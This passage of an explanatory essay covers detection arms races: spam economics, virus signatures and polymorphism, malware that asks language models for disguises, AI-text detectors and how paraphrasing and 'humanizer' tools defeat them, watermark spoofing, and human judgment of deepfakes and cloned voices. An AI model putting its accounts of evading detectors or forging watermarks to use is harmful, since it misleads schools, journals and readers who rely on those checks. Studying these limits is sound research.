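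The 28 orders would have been worth $2,731.88, or about $0.000008 per message. Spammers who hired someone else's botnet paid a little under $80 per million messages, or about $0.00008 each, ten times what each message brought in. The campaign probably made money only because Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves and paid no delivery fee. Since the researchers saw about 1.5% of the botnet's traffic, they estimated that the whole operation could bring in about $3.5 million a year. That estimate is based on 28 sales from one campaign, so it could easily be wrong by 40%, even if that month was typical.

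Such a small profit per message makes a partial defense valuable. If a better filter halves the number of messages that reach an inbox, the spammer's income also halves, while the cost of sending stays the same. Graham had predicted this in 2002. He argued that filters would also force spammers to tone down their sales pitches, which would reduce the response rate further. (Proposals to make senders spend computing time on each message aimed at the other side of the calculation.)

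Spammers also have to collect their customers' money. Another group of researchers placed orders with spammers' shops and traced the whole business, from domains and servers to delivery. They found that three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods the spam advertised. Spammers could replace a blocked domain or server cheaply and quickly, but getting a new merchant account took days or weeks. In the four months after the study, many of the sellers changed banks. Three moved to a bank the researchers had not seen before, and the others switched among banks already identified.

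The researchers suggested that American card companies refuse certain payments to those banks. The companies could update a list of banks after a few test purchases, faster than a spammer could open a new merchant account. This defense works equally well no matter how good the spammers' software is. But it only applies to spam that sells something by card, because a criminal who wants a password, or a bank transfer from a company's accounts department, doesn't need a merchant account.

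### Gmail's rules and AI-written spam

Google says Gmail now blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which it put in 2023 at nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that rate, up to about 15 million a day would still get through. Outsiders can't check the figure because only Google sees everything that arrives. The blocking rate also doesn't measure how many legitimate messages Gmail blocks by mistake.

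In February 2024, Google tightened its rules for bulk senders, those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. They must authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, make it easy to unsubscribe, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Google later said that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. This shows that many senders either complied or stopped sending, but it doesn't measure spam, since spammers can authenticate their mail too.

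The rules also weaken one of the filter's old advantages, which was that it made no extra work for legitimate senders. A company with a newsletter now has to configure three standards correctly or risk not reaching its readers. This is still much less of a burden than a CAPTCHA, because the company does it once and people who just email friends can leave it to their email provider.

Spammers have started to use AI to write their messages. Working with university researchers, the email security company Barracuda estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam in their sample by April 2025, but only about 14% of the messages in which a criminal impersonates a colleague or business partner to get money. These estimates depend on software that guesses whether a machine wrote a text, and such software makes mistakes.

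The sample also consisted of messages that Barracuda had detected, so the 51% can't show whether AI-written spam gets through more often, only that filters still catch a great deal of it. A language model can correct the spelling, vary each copy and add many innocent words, which makes the text less useful as evidence. But the message usually still needs a link or some other way to respond, and it has to be sent from somewhere. Similarly, Graham predicted in 2002 that filters would reduce spam to a bland sentence and a web address. The filter's decision would then depend mostly on the address.

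### Fraud that reads like ordinary mail

Graham argued that a spammer could beat a learned filter only by making spam indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, and that this would be very hard for somebody with something to sell. It is easier for targeted fraud. Accountants get real messages asking them to pay a supplier's invoice into a new account, so a fraudulent one looks ordinary. The fraudulent message may contain no link, and if the criminal has broken into the supplier's email account, it comes from the right domain, passes every authentication check and benefits from the supplier's good reputation.

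Filters' other advantages are also much weaker against this kind of fraud. Few people report the messages as spam, because there may be only one copy and the recipient may not recognize it as fraud. A company also can't tolerate many misses. If one fraudulent message in 10,000 led to a payment of $50,000, each message would be worth $5 on average to the criminal, about 600,000 times as much as one of Storm's pharmacy advertisements. Halving the number that get through would still leave the fraud very profitable. Filters have kept up with mass advertising much better than with this kind of fraud.

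Filtering has also worked better for large providers than for small ones. A provider with hundreds of millions of users gets fresh labels all day and sees the same spam campaign arrive at thousands of accounts. A small company that runs its own mail server has neither advantage. In the Storm study, many domains that each received little spam, but together received a considerable amount, appeared to have no effective protection. Small operators can buy filtering from a larger firm or use a shared blocklist, but then they depend on someone else's data and judgment. They also depend on large providers to accept their outgoing mail, because Gmail's filter may mistake a small server with little sending history for a spammer's.

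## Signatures defeated by automatic variation: computer viruses and machine-written text

Spammers got past keyword filters by typing words like "V1agra", which didn't match the filter's keyword but was still readable. By 1990, virus writers had automated this trick with viruses whose copies did the same thing but had different code. A student can now do something similar with a machine-written essay by having a second program reword it until a detector no longer flags it.

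With CAPTCHAs, the attacker had to recognize each new variant, but here that harder job falls to antivirus companies and schools.

### Scanning for a fixed pattern

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, so that it runs whenever they do. Early antivirus software recognized each virus by its signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of the virus and, as far as anyone knew, in no ordinary program. Analysts looked for signatures in the infected files they received, and the scanner searched each file for every signature on its list.

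Matching a 16-byte signature produces few false positives. There are 256¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible sequences of 16 bytes, so a harmless file will hardly ever contain a particular one by accident. Real programs aren't random bytes, so analysts still had to check for accidental matches. But a scanner can't detect a virus until someone has caught a copy, and it only works if every copy contains the same signature.

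Virus writers removed the common part in stages:

- An encrypted virus keeps most of itself scrambled, with a different key for each copy. The short routine that unscrambles the rest stays the same, so antivirus companies took their signatures from that routine.
- A polymorphic virus varies the unscrambling routine too. A virus called 1260 did this in 1990.
- A metamorphic virus can do without the scrambling. It rewrites its whole program with each copy, replacing instructions with others that have the same effect.

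Programs can vary this much because there are many ways to write the same calculation. Adding 2 to a number, for example, gives the same result as adding 1 twice. If a program has 20 steps and there are four equivalent ways to write each one, it has 4²⁰ versions, or about a trillion. A signature taken from one version may miss nearly all the others.

At first, writing a polymorphic virus took considerable skill. Around 1992, a virus writer who called himself Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a module that other people could attach to their own viruses. Antivirus companies then had to recognize the engine's output, whatever virus it was hiding.

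### Cohen's proof

Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, proved in the 1980s that no program can identify all viruses without error. Suppose a program D could correctly classify every program as a virus or not a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs D on its own code, does nothing if D classifies it as a virus, and spreads if D doesn't. D would be wrong in both cases, so no detector can always be right, regardless of the computer's speed or the programmer's skill.

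The proof didn't end antivirus work, because it shows only that every detector makes at least one mistake. Mistakes could still be rare, and they might not involve any virus that someone has released. A detector can also avoid false negatives completely if its owner will accept false positives. For example, a company can let its computers run only ten approved programs and block everything else, without deciding which of the blocked programs are viruses.

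Cohen's limit applies equally to weak and strong machines, so it isn't a capability gap either. In practice, the number of variants was a much more pressing problem for antivirus companies.

### Looking at what the program does

However often a virus changes its appearance, it still has to unscramble itself, spread and do whatever its author wants. Antivirus companies therefore began to run suspicious programs in an emulator, a software imitation of a computer where they can do no damage. Once an encrypted or polymorphic virus has unscrambled itself there, the scanner can search the emulator's memory for an ordinary signature.

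Emulation is slow, however. At one second per file, a full scan of 200,000 files would take more than two days. Scanners therefore stop the emulator early, so a virus can escape detection by waiting until the emulator stops. It can also check for signs of an emulator and do nothing suspicious if it finds them. A metamorphic virus has no constant body even while running, so the scanner has to recognize it by some more general feature.

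Behavior monitoring avoids some of these problems by watching programs as they run on the real computer. If a program starts overwriting all the user's documents, the monitor can flag it as likely ransomware, whatever its code looks like. But the monitor may not react until some of the documents are lost, and it may mistake backup software for ransomware because backups also access thousands of files in a few minutes.

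### Asking where the file came from

With code signing, a software company attaches a cryptographic signature to its program, which is unrelated to the byte-pattern signatures that virus scanners look for. If anyone changes a single byte of the program, the signature check fails. Better software doesn't help anyone forge the signature, but criminals can steal a company's signing key or register a company of their own. Like DKIM in email, code signing provides a name whose reputation others can track.

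File reputation applies the same idea to individual downloads. In 2013 Moheeb Rajab and colleagues at Google described CAMP (Content-Agnostic Malware Protection), a system built into the Chrome browser. Chrome first checks whether it can recognize a download as safe or dangerous without contacting Google. If it can't, it sends Google information such as the file's fingerprint, web address and signer. Google's servers then classify the file using their records of it and its source, without needing to analyze its code.

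A virus writer who gives every victim a different file can evade signatures, but not necessarily this system. A popular program has the same fingerprint on millions of computers, while a new file may look suspicious because nobody has downloaded it before. This also causes more false positives for small developers, whose new programs have no history either, much as Gmail mistakes some small mail servers for spammers.

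Antivirus companies now see hundreds of thousands of new malicious files a day. A list of exact patterns is still an efficient way to stop unchanged copies, so companies have kept it and added the other methods alongside it.

### Malware that asks a language model for a disguise

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, found an experimental program that used a language model to rewrite itself. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls it PROMPTFLUX. It was a dropper, a program that installs other software. It requested new code from Gemini, Google's AI model, that antivirus software wouldn't recognize. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour.

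At that rate, each infected computer would produce 8,760 versions a year. But PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. In the samples that Google examined, the developer had disabled the self-update function, and Google saw no sign that the program could break into a victim's computer or network.

The design also had an old weakness, which was that some parts never changed. Every rewritten version had to contain the same decoy program, the same instructions for the next rewrite and the same API key, the password that gave it access to Gemini. A scanner can look for those. Google could also cut off the program's access to the model, and Google did disable the accounts and other resources involved. The Mutation Engine did not depend on an internet connection or on a company that was trying to stop it.

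An attacker could avoid being cut off by using stolen keys or a model that runs on their own computers. PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian government hackers used against Ukraine in 2025, probably relied on stolen keys. It had a language model write the commands for collecting documents, so the program didn't have to contain them, but it did not rewrite itself.

The 2026 reports don't clearly show self-rewriting malware being used successfully. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described HONESTCUE, which had Gemini write the code for its next stage and then ran that code in memory without saving it as a file, leaving less for a scanner to inspect. Google thought one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea. The May edition describes HONESTCUE as modifying itself, which contradicts the February account and seems to come from confusing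 it with PROMPTFLUX.

The May report also covers CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that Russian-linked hackers had used against Ukrainian organizations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code that a language model appears to have written to hide the harmful part. The disguise was rather clumsy, since comments in CANFAIL's code marked the blocks that did nothing, and LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Once written, the malware didn't need to contact the model.

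According to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous*, Google was reporting by September that attackers used AI to make malware harder to detect, though many techniques were still being tested. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* reports that a Chinese group, BASIN CASTLE, used language models to disguise malicious code. Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

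Two months later, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, describes the main evidence, a system called exploit_agent that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. The system analyzed new software updates to identify the weaknesses they repaired, then tried to attack computers that hadn't yet installed the updates. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that most attackers were still exploiting known problems, but much faster and on a larger scale.

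Faster attacks of this kind are probably a bigger change for defenders than malware that rewrites itself. Antivirus companies have dealt with automatic variation since 1990, and their newer methods don't depend on a file resembling one seen before. But a company that takes a month to install updates has also relied on a capability gap, because attackers needed time to study those updates.

### Detecting machine-written text

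Plagiarism software compares an essay with stored documents, much as early virus scanners compared files with stored signatures. A language model writes new sentences, so there may be nothing to match. Detectors of machine-written text therefore look for statistical regularities.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities, and it mostly chooses likely ones. A detector can use a language model to measure how likely the choices in a text were on average. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), this is the simplest method, and a high average suggests a machine. DetectGPT (2023) refines the method by making small changes to the text and measuring how the score changes. If a model wrote the text, the score drops noticeably because most changes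 replace a likely choice with a less likely one. Changes to a person's text affect the score less because the original choices were less predictable.

Other detectors learn from examples, as spam filters do. OpenAI trained one on human writing and text from 34 language models, and released it in early 2023.

Krishna, Song and colleagues tested such detectors against DIPPER, a program they built that rewords whole paragraphs and can reorder their content (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). They had language models continue passages from Wikipedia for about 300 words or word parts, and set each detector to flag 1% of human texts. The table shows how many machine-written texts the detectors caught before and after DIPPER reworded them at its strongest setting.

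| Detector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL, reworded | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% | 0% | not reported |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% | 30.0% | 15.6% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Watermark | 100% | 57.2% | not tested | not tested |

The reworded GPT-2 XL texts kept their meaning in 94.3% of cases, according to the researchers' automatic measure. DIPPER made only one attempt at rewording each text, but a real user could keep trying until the detector no longer flagged it.

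The best-known result, the fall from 70.3% to 4.6%, was for text from GPT-2 XL, which was already an old and weak model in 2023. On GPT-3.5, which was much closer to what people were using, DetectGPT detected none of the text at this setting and OpenAI's classifier missed 70% of it, even before any paraphrasing. OpenAI withdrew its classifier later in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### Watermarks and stored copies

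The watermark held up best in these tests because it is a pattern deliberately added to the text. Before each word, the program uses a secret rule that depends on the previous word to divide the possible next words into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the model favor green words. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green words. If half of all words are green, a person who writes 300 words will use about 150 green ones by chance. A text with 200 green words would be nearly six standard deviations above that.

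Rewording replaces some of the green words with red ones. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran paraphrasing programs repeatedly on their own output. This cut detection of watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7%, with 1% of human texts flagged. It also made the texts somewhat worse, which a spammer would probably accept but a student might not. Human raters gave about 77% of the paraphrases one of the top two scores out of five for preserving the content.

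A watermark also protects against misuse only if all the major models have one, since users can otherwise switch to a model without it. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that someone who queries a watermarked model often enough can learn which words it favors, then write a text by hand that the detector attributes to the model. An attacker could use this to embarrass the model's developer with offensive text that the model never wrote.

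Krishna and colleagues proposed a defense that returns to matching. The company that runs the model stores all of the model's output. A search program then checks a suspicious text against this database for something with a similar meaning, so rewording does little to avoid detection. With 15 million stored texts and the same 1% false-positive rate, the method caught 97.3% of reworded passages in a collection of books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia.

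Like an emulator, this method looks for something the attacker wants to keep. But in tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing cut its detection rate from 100% to below 60%. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, reports a larger drop of 75% after five rounds and notes that nobody knows whether the search missed text that had kept its meaning or the paraphrasing had changed the meaning.

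The method also requires a company to keep its users' conversations and let others search them in some form, which raises privacy concerns. And it can't find text from a model that someone runs on their own computer.

### A limit on every detector

Antivirus software can look for harmful behavior, but machine-written text doesn't have to differ from human text. If a model wrote exactly as people do, its text alone would contain no evidence that a machine wrote it. Sadasivan and colleagues formalized this as a mathematical limit on how well any possible detector can work.

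The limit uses two quantities. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of text differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that a machine and a person produce a text from any one set of texts. TV is 0 if the two write identically and 1 if they never write the same thing. The limit is:

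AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.1, this gives 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is only slightly better than guessing.

An example with the best possible detector makes the formula easier to understand. With a TV of 0.1, suppose that 10% of machine texts are of a kind that people never write, 10% of human texts are of a kind that machines never write, and the rest are indistinguishable. Given one machine text and one human text, the detector can tell which is which unless both come from the indistinguishable 90%, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. It then has to guess and is right half the time, so its total score is 0.19 + 0.405 = 0.595.

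The share of machine-written texts that a detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text. If a school accepts a 1% false-positive rate and TV is 0.1, a detector can catch at most 11% of machine-written essays. A detector can reach an AUROC of 0.9, which is still too low to justify accusing anyone, only if TV is at least 0.55.

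The mathematics is sound, but the argument that detection will become impossible also requires TV to become small. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it could, because people can train models to imitate human writing. They present estimates in which more advanced models have a smaller TV, though they also say that TV is hard to estimate from a limited number of texts. But training a model to give clear, helpful answers doesn't necessarily make it write more like a person.

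Krishna and colleagues object that their retrieval method isn't subject to the limit, because it doesn't depend on how good the text is. They are right in the sense that a detector with the database has more information than the text alone provides. It only needs to check whether the model has already produced something very similar, however well the text imitates human style.

### More text from the same source

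In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) accept the formula but reply that a detector often has more than one sample. Even if human and machine sentences are very similar, large collections of them differ much more. They show that TV approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent samples grows.

In the example above, each machine text had a 10% chance of being identifiable as machine-written. The chance that none of 20 such texts is identifiable is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. TV therefore rises from 0.1 for one text to 0.88 for the group, and the limit on AUROC rises to 0.99.

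Detection may improve much more slowly with extra samples when the difference is less clear-cut. Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 55% of machine texts and 45% of human texts, and the two kinds of text are otherwise identical. TV is again 0.1, but a detector needs about 270 texts from the same source to be right 95% of the time.

Both calculations assume that the samples are independent and that the same author, human or machine, produced them all. These assumptions are fairly realistic for an account that posts thousands of product reviews. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review of detection methods, suggests combining several posts by one author when each is too short to judge. A teacher with one 500-word essay can't do this. The essay's sentences aren't independent of each other, and the student may have written half of them and a machine the rest.

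### What newer detectors can do

Newer commercial detectors are much more accurate than those of 2023 on text written entirely by a model. GPTZero now trains on large collections of human text and text from several models. Pangram, a competitor, also trains on pairs consisting of a human text and a language model's close imitation of it, so that the detector can't rely on differences in subject or length. ChatGPT's answers tended to be longer than people's answers to the same questions, so a detector trained on those answers could mistake a long human text for a machine's.

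Vendors of AI-text detectors advertise nearly perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists Pangram's claim of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text and GPTZero's claim of 99.76% accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.08%.

Some independent tests come close to this. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gave both detectors 200 human texts from a standard collection, along with texts from recent frontier models, and neither made a mistake. However, a sample of 200 human texts can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors. Pangram had the highest average score, 0.982, followed by GPTZero at 0.909. Originality.ai, another commercial product, caught more machine text than some competitors but also flagged more human text.

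Detectors still do worse when somebody tries to evade them. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested detectors on text from DeepSeek. GPTZero caught the original text 94.1% of the time, but this fell to 82.3% after ordinary paraphrasing and 52% after the text was run through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites machine text to make it seem human. Another detector, Copyleaks, caught 81.2% after paraphrasing and 71% after humanizing.

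The two leading detectors also disagree fairly often outside the laboratory. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled human and 500 that it had labeled AI. The detectors disagreed on 118. In 108 of these cases, Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. One detector must have been wrong in each disagreement, but we can't tell which because nobody knows who wrote the articles.

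### Whole texts and reworded ones

For a school or a journal, the most important measure of a detector is how often it flags human writing as machine-written. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts written by people, and it wrongly flagged one, a false-positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval up to 0.11%). A university that checked 10,000 honest essays at that rate would wrongly accuse about two students, or eleven at the top of the interval. At the 1% rate that researchers used in 2023, it would accuse a hundred. Krishna and colleagues already thought that rate was probably too high in practice.

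But Pangram missed many human-written abstracts that a language model had rewritten. It labeled 26.5% of these as fully human in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. The test counted an abstract as caught even if Pangram labeled it only "AI-assisted".

If a detector catches 55% of the rewritten abstracts in the field where it does worst, and flags almost no human ones, TV for that kind of text must be around 0.55 or more. So in 2026 human and machine writing were still far from identical, at least in scientific abstracts, and the theoretical limit had not made detection impossible.

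A detector's user can catch more mixed texts by acting on weaker evidence, but will also make more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays written before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". Counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident judgments as well raised its false-positive rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher when its "mixed" labels were counted.

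Many universities and journals let people use AI to polish their language but not to write for them. Enforcing such a rule requires a detector that can tell the two apart, but the same tools are weakest on these mixed texts. Pangram's miss rate on rewritten abstracts also depended strongly on which version of a language model rewrote them. As with virus signatures, a detector that works well this year may need new samples when the next model comes out.

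## Human rules of thumb for spotting fakes and fraud

Long before anyone sold a detector for machine-written text, people had to judge for themselves whether a letter, a photograph or a phone call was genuine. Banks, employers and newspapers gave them rules of thumb, and each rule relied on something that machines, or the criminals using them, did badly:

- A letter full of spelling mistakes is probably a scam. Many scammers wrote in a foreign language, and no program could cheaply turn their drafts into fluent English.
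- A picture with odd hands is probably artificial. Fingers bend, overlap and hide one another, so hands look different in almost every photograph, and early image generators often drew too many fingers or too few.
- A face that never blinks is probably a deepfake, a video in which software has put one person's face on another's body. The software had learned from photographs of people with their eyes open.
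- A stiff voice on the phone is probably a recording or a machine. Early speech software pronounced words clearly but got the rhythm and emphasis of sentences wrong.

All four rules concern the quality of the forger's tools rather than the fraud itself, such as an unexpected request for money. A criminal with better tools can therefore get past them without changing anything else.

### Why a scammer might want a bad letter

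The spelling rule assumes that scammers would write better letters if they could. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Herley argued that a ridiculous letter can be more profitable than a believable one. Sending a million emails costs very little. As StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains the argument, the largest cost is dealing with the people who reply, because some of them, the scammer's false positives, realize it is a scam and drop out without paying. A far-fetched tale about West African riches puts most of these people off at the start and leaves the scammer with the most gullible.

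Suppose each victim pays $2,000 and each person who drops out wastes $20 worth of the scammer's time. A believable letter brings 1,000 replies, including 5 from people who pay. The scammer collects $10,000 but spends $19,900 worth of time on the other 995. An absurd letter brings only 50 replies, including 4 from victims, so the scammer collects $8,000 and spends $920 worth of time on the other 46. Under these assumptions, the fraud loses money unless at least one reply in 101 comes from a victim.

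This economic model doesn't show what scammers had in mind. Herley's abstract refers to the story, not the spelling. The point about typos comes from CBS News' *Why do Nigerian email scammers say they're from Nigeria?*, which reported on his work. But the reasoning extends naturally to spelling, since mistakes also put off careful readers. If so, bad spelling was not just a sign that scammers couldn't write better, and a well-spelled letter could still be a scam.

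The same reasoning suggests that language models will make crude letters less common. If a model can answer each reply for ten cents, the believable letter in the example earns about $9,900 and the absurd one just under $8,000. The scammer then has no reason to discourage anyone from replying.

### How long deepfakes went without blinking

*In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) explained why early deepfakes didn't blink. An adult at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds each time. Li, Chang and Lyu estimated that a photograph taken at a random moment would catch a blink about 7.5% of the time, and that photographs online show closed eyes much less often. Software that learns a face from online photographs has very few closed eyes to copy.

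The researchers built a program that follows an eye from frame to frame and decides whether it is open. It scored 0.99 out of 1 at telling open eyes from closed ones, but that score doesn't measure how well it tells real videos from fake ones. They didn't test human viewers, yet Gizmodo described the missing blinks as a flaw that "even the average person would notice".

Viewers who followed the rule would have flagged many genuine videos as fake. If people blinked at random moments 17 times a minute, about 24% of genuine five-second clips would contain no blink. People blink less while reading, perhaps 4.5 times a minute, and Li and colleagues point out that many politicians on video are probably reading. At that rate, about 10% of genuine 30-second clips would contain no blink.

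Generators had fixed the blinking problem by September 2023, according to *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (University at Buffalo, 2023). The rule lasted five years at most, and probably much less, since developers could add footage of people blinking to the training data once they knew it was missing. Later clues also stopped working. Lyu (2026) wrote in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that new video models no longer produce the flicker and warping around the eyes and jawline that investigators had relied on. He added that a few seconds of audio are now enough to clone a voice with natural intonation, pauses and breathing, so listening for a stiff voice no longer works either.

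### Trusting the wrong clues

People use their own clues as well as the rules experts give them. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) studied these clues in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. In six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings, some written by people and the rest by language models. In the three main experiments, readers identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

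The readers weren't guessing at random, because they agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would explain. They shared some useful clues and some misleading ones:

| Feature of the text | Effect on readers | Actual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical passages | 10.5% more likely to suspect AI | 23% more likely to be AI |
| Repetition | 8% more likely to suspect AI | 47% more likely to be AI |
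| Grammatical mistakes | 5% more likely to suspect AI | 15% less likely to be AI |
| Family topics, "I" and "my" | Less likely to suspect AI | No significant difference |

Another 1,300 people marked which texts seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without having to say who wrote them. A simple program that used only the marks for nonsense and repetition identified the source 58.8% of the time. Readers could evidently notice the useful clues, but their other beliefs canceled out the benefit.

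Jakesch and colleagues then trained a program to predict which texts readers would take for human, and used it to select machine-written profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written. This required knowledge of what readers believe, but not a better language model. A widely known rule of thumb can therefore help a criminal decide what to put in and what to leave out.

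### Faces, voices and video

Untrained people do about as badly with faces. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of artificial face images, many of which found that people were close to chance on the better fakes. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports that some research suggests people find synthetic faces more trustworthy than real ones. Knowing the person may not help much, since Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found similar difficulty with familiar faces in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

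Someone who answers the phone usually wonders who is calling, and may not consider whether the caller is a machine. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested how well people can answer both questions. They cloned the voices of 220 people from two recordings each, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. In the first test, 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The median listener said yes for 83% of pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, but for only 11% of pairs that combined two different people with similar voices.

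In the second test, 300 other listeners judged whether single clips were real or artificial. They recognized 60.8% of the clones, but also took 32.6% of the real voices for artificial ones. Anyone who hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial would hang up on a third of genuine callers. If one call in 1,000 came from a clone, only about one in 540 of the rejected calls would be fake. (Listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips, so a real conversation may give them a better chance than these clips, which lasted about five seconds on average.)

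Video results also need both the rate at which people recognize fakes and the rate at which they call real clips fake, because people can't tell the clips apart if the two rates are equal. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed silent five-second clips of people speaking to an estimated 118 students. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) compared clips made from a written description (text-to-video) with clips animated from a still picture (image-to-video). *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports a better result for a different set of deepfakes.

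| Study and material | Fakes recognized | Real ones called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, cloned voices | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Shykula and colleagues, silent speakers | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, text-to-video | 43% | 36% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, image-to-video | 79% | 36% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, deepfake videos | 72% | 21% |

The students tested by Shykula and colleagues had some ability to tell real clips from fakes. They recognized 52.6% of the fakes made by newer generators and called only 24% of real clips fake, so with equal numbers of each they would be right about 64% of the time. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as barely above chance, which is too pessimistic. The same students recognized 70% to 75% of the fakes in two older collections, with about the same accuracy on real clips, so the newer generators had clearly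 made the task harder.

The students recognized 25.2% of the fakes that one generator, LTX 2.3, made from still pictures. They called real clips fake at almost exactly the same rate, so they probably saw no difference. In the other study, clips made from still pictures were the easiest fakes to recognize. Which kind of fake looks worse depends on the generator and the subject, so viewers can't rely on a general rule.

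People also can't tell when they are likely to be wrong. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were less accurate on deepfakes than on real videos but felt equally confident about both. Advice to check anything suspicious doesn't help when a fake looks fine.

### Five minutes of conversation

Unlike a forged picture, which is prepared in advance, a conversation lets people ask unexpected questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant chat by text with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. With the same instruction, they chose Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They chose GPT-4o, a baseline,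 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules (23%).

A year earlier, the same researchers had run a test that was easier to interpret, in which each participant spoke to one partner and said whether it was human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. The 54% and the 73% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Participants in both tests knew they might be talking to a machine, a warning that targets of fraud usually don't get.

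### Whether practice keeps up

The best evidence for human judgment comes from people who often use language models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read 300 nonfiction articles and say whether each was written by a person or a model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro). The majority vote of five readers who often used such models for writing was wrong about only one article. It was more accurate than most of the automated detectors in the study, even on text reworded to avoid detection.

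Voting accounts for part of this success. Five independent readers who are each right 93% of the time will reach a correct majority about 99.7% of the time. A teacher or editor reading alone doesn't get that benefit, but 93% would still be far better than the 50% to 52% that Jakesch and colleagues measured. The readers in Jakesch and colleagues' study also saw short profiles written by older models, while Russell and colleagues' readers saw whole articles. Experience probably matters too. The expert readers relied heavily on words that the models favored, along with subtler features that automatic detectors have trouble assessing.

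Frequent users of language models get correctly labeled examples of machine-written text in every session, because they know the model wrote what they just asked it for. Spam filters get labeled examples in a similar way when people press the spam button. When a new model comes out, frequent users start seeing examples of its style, so practice may well keep their ability to spot machine-written text up to date, as long as each new model still has a recognizable style.

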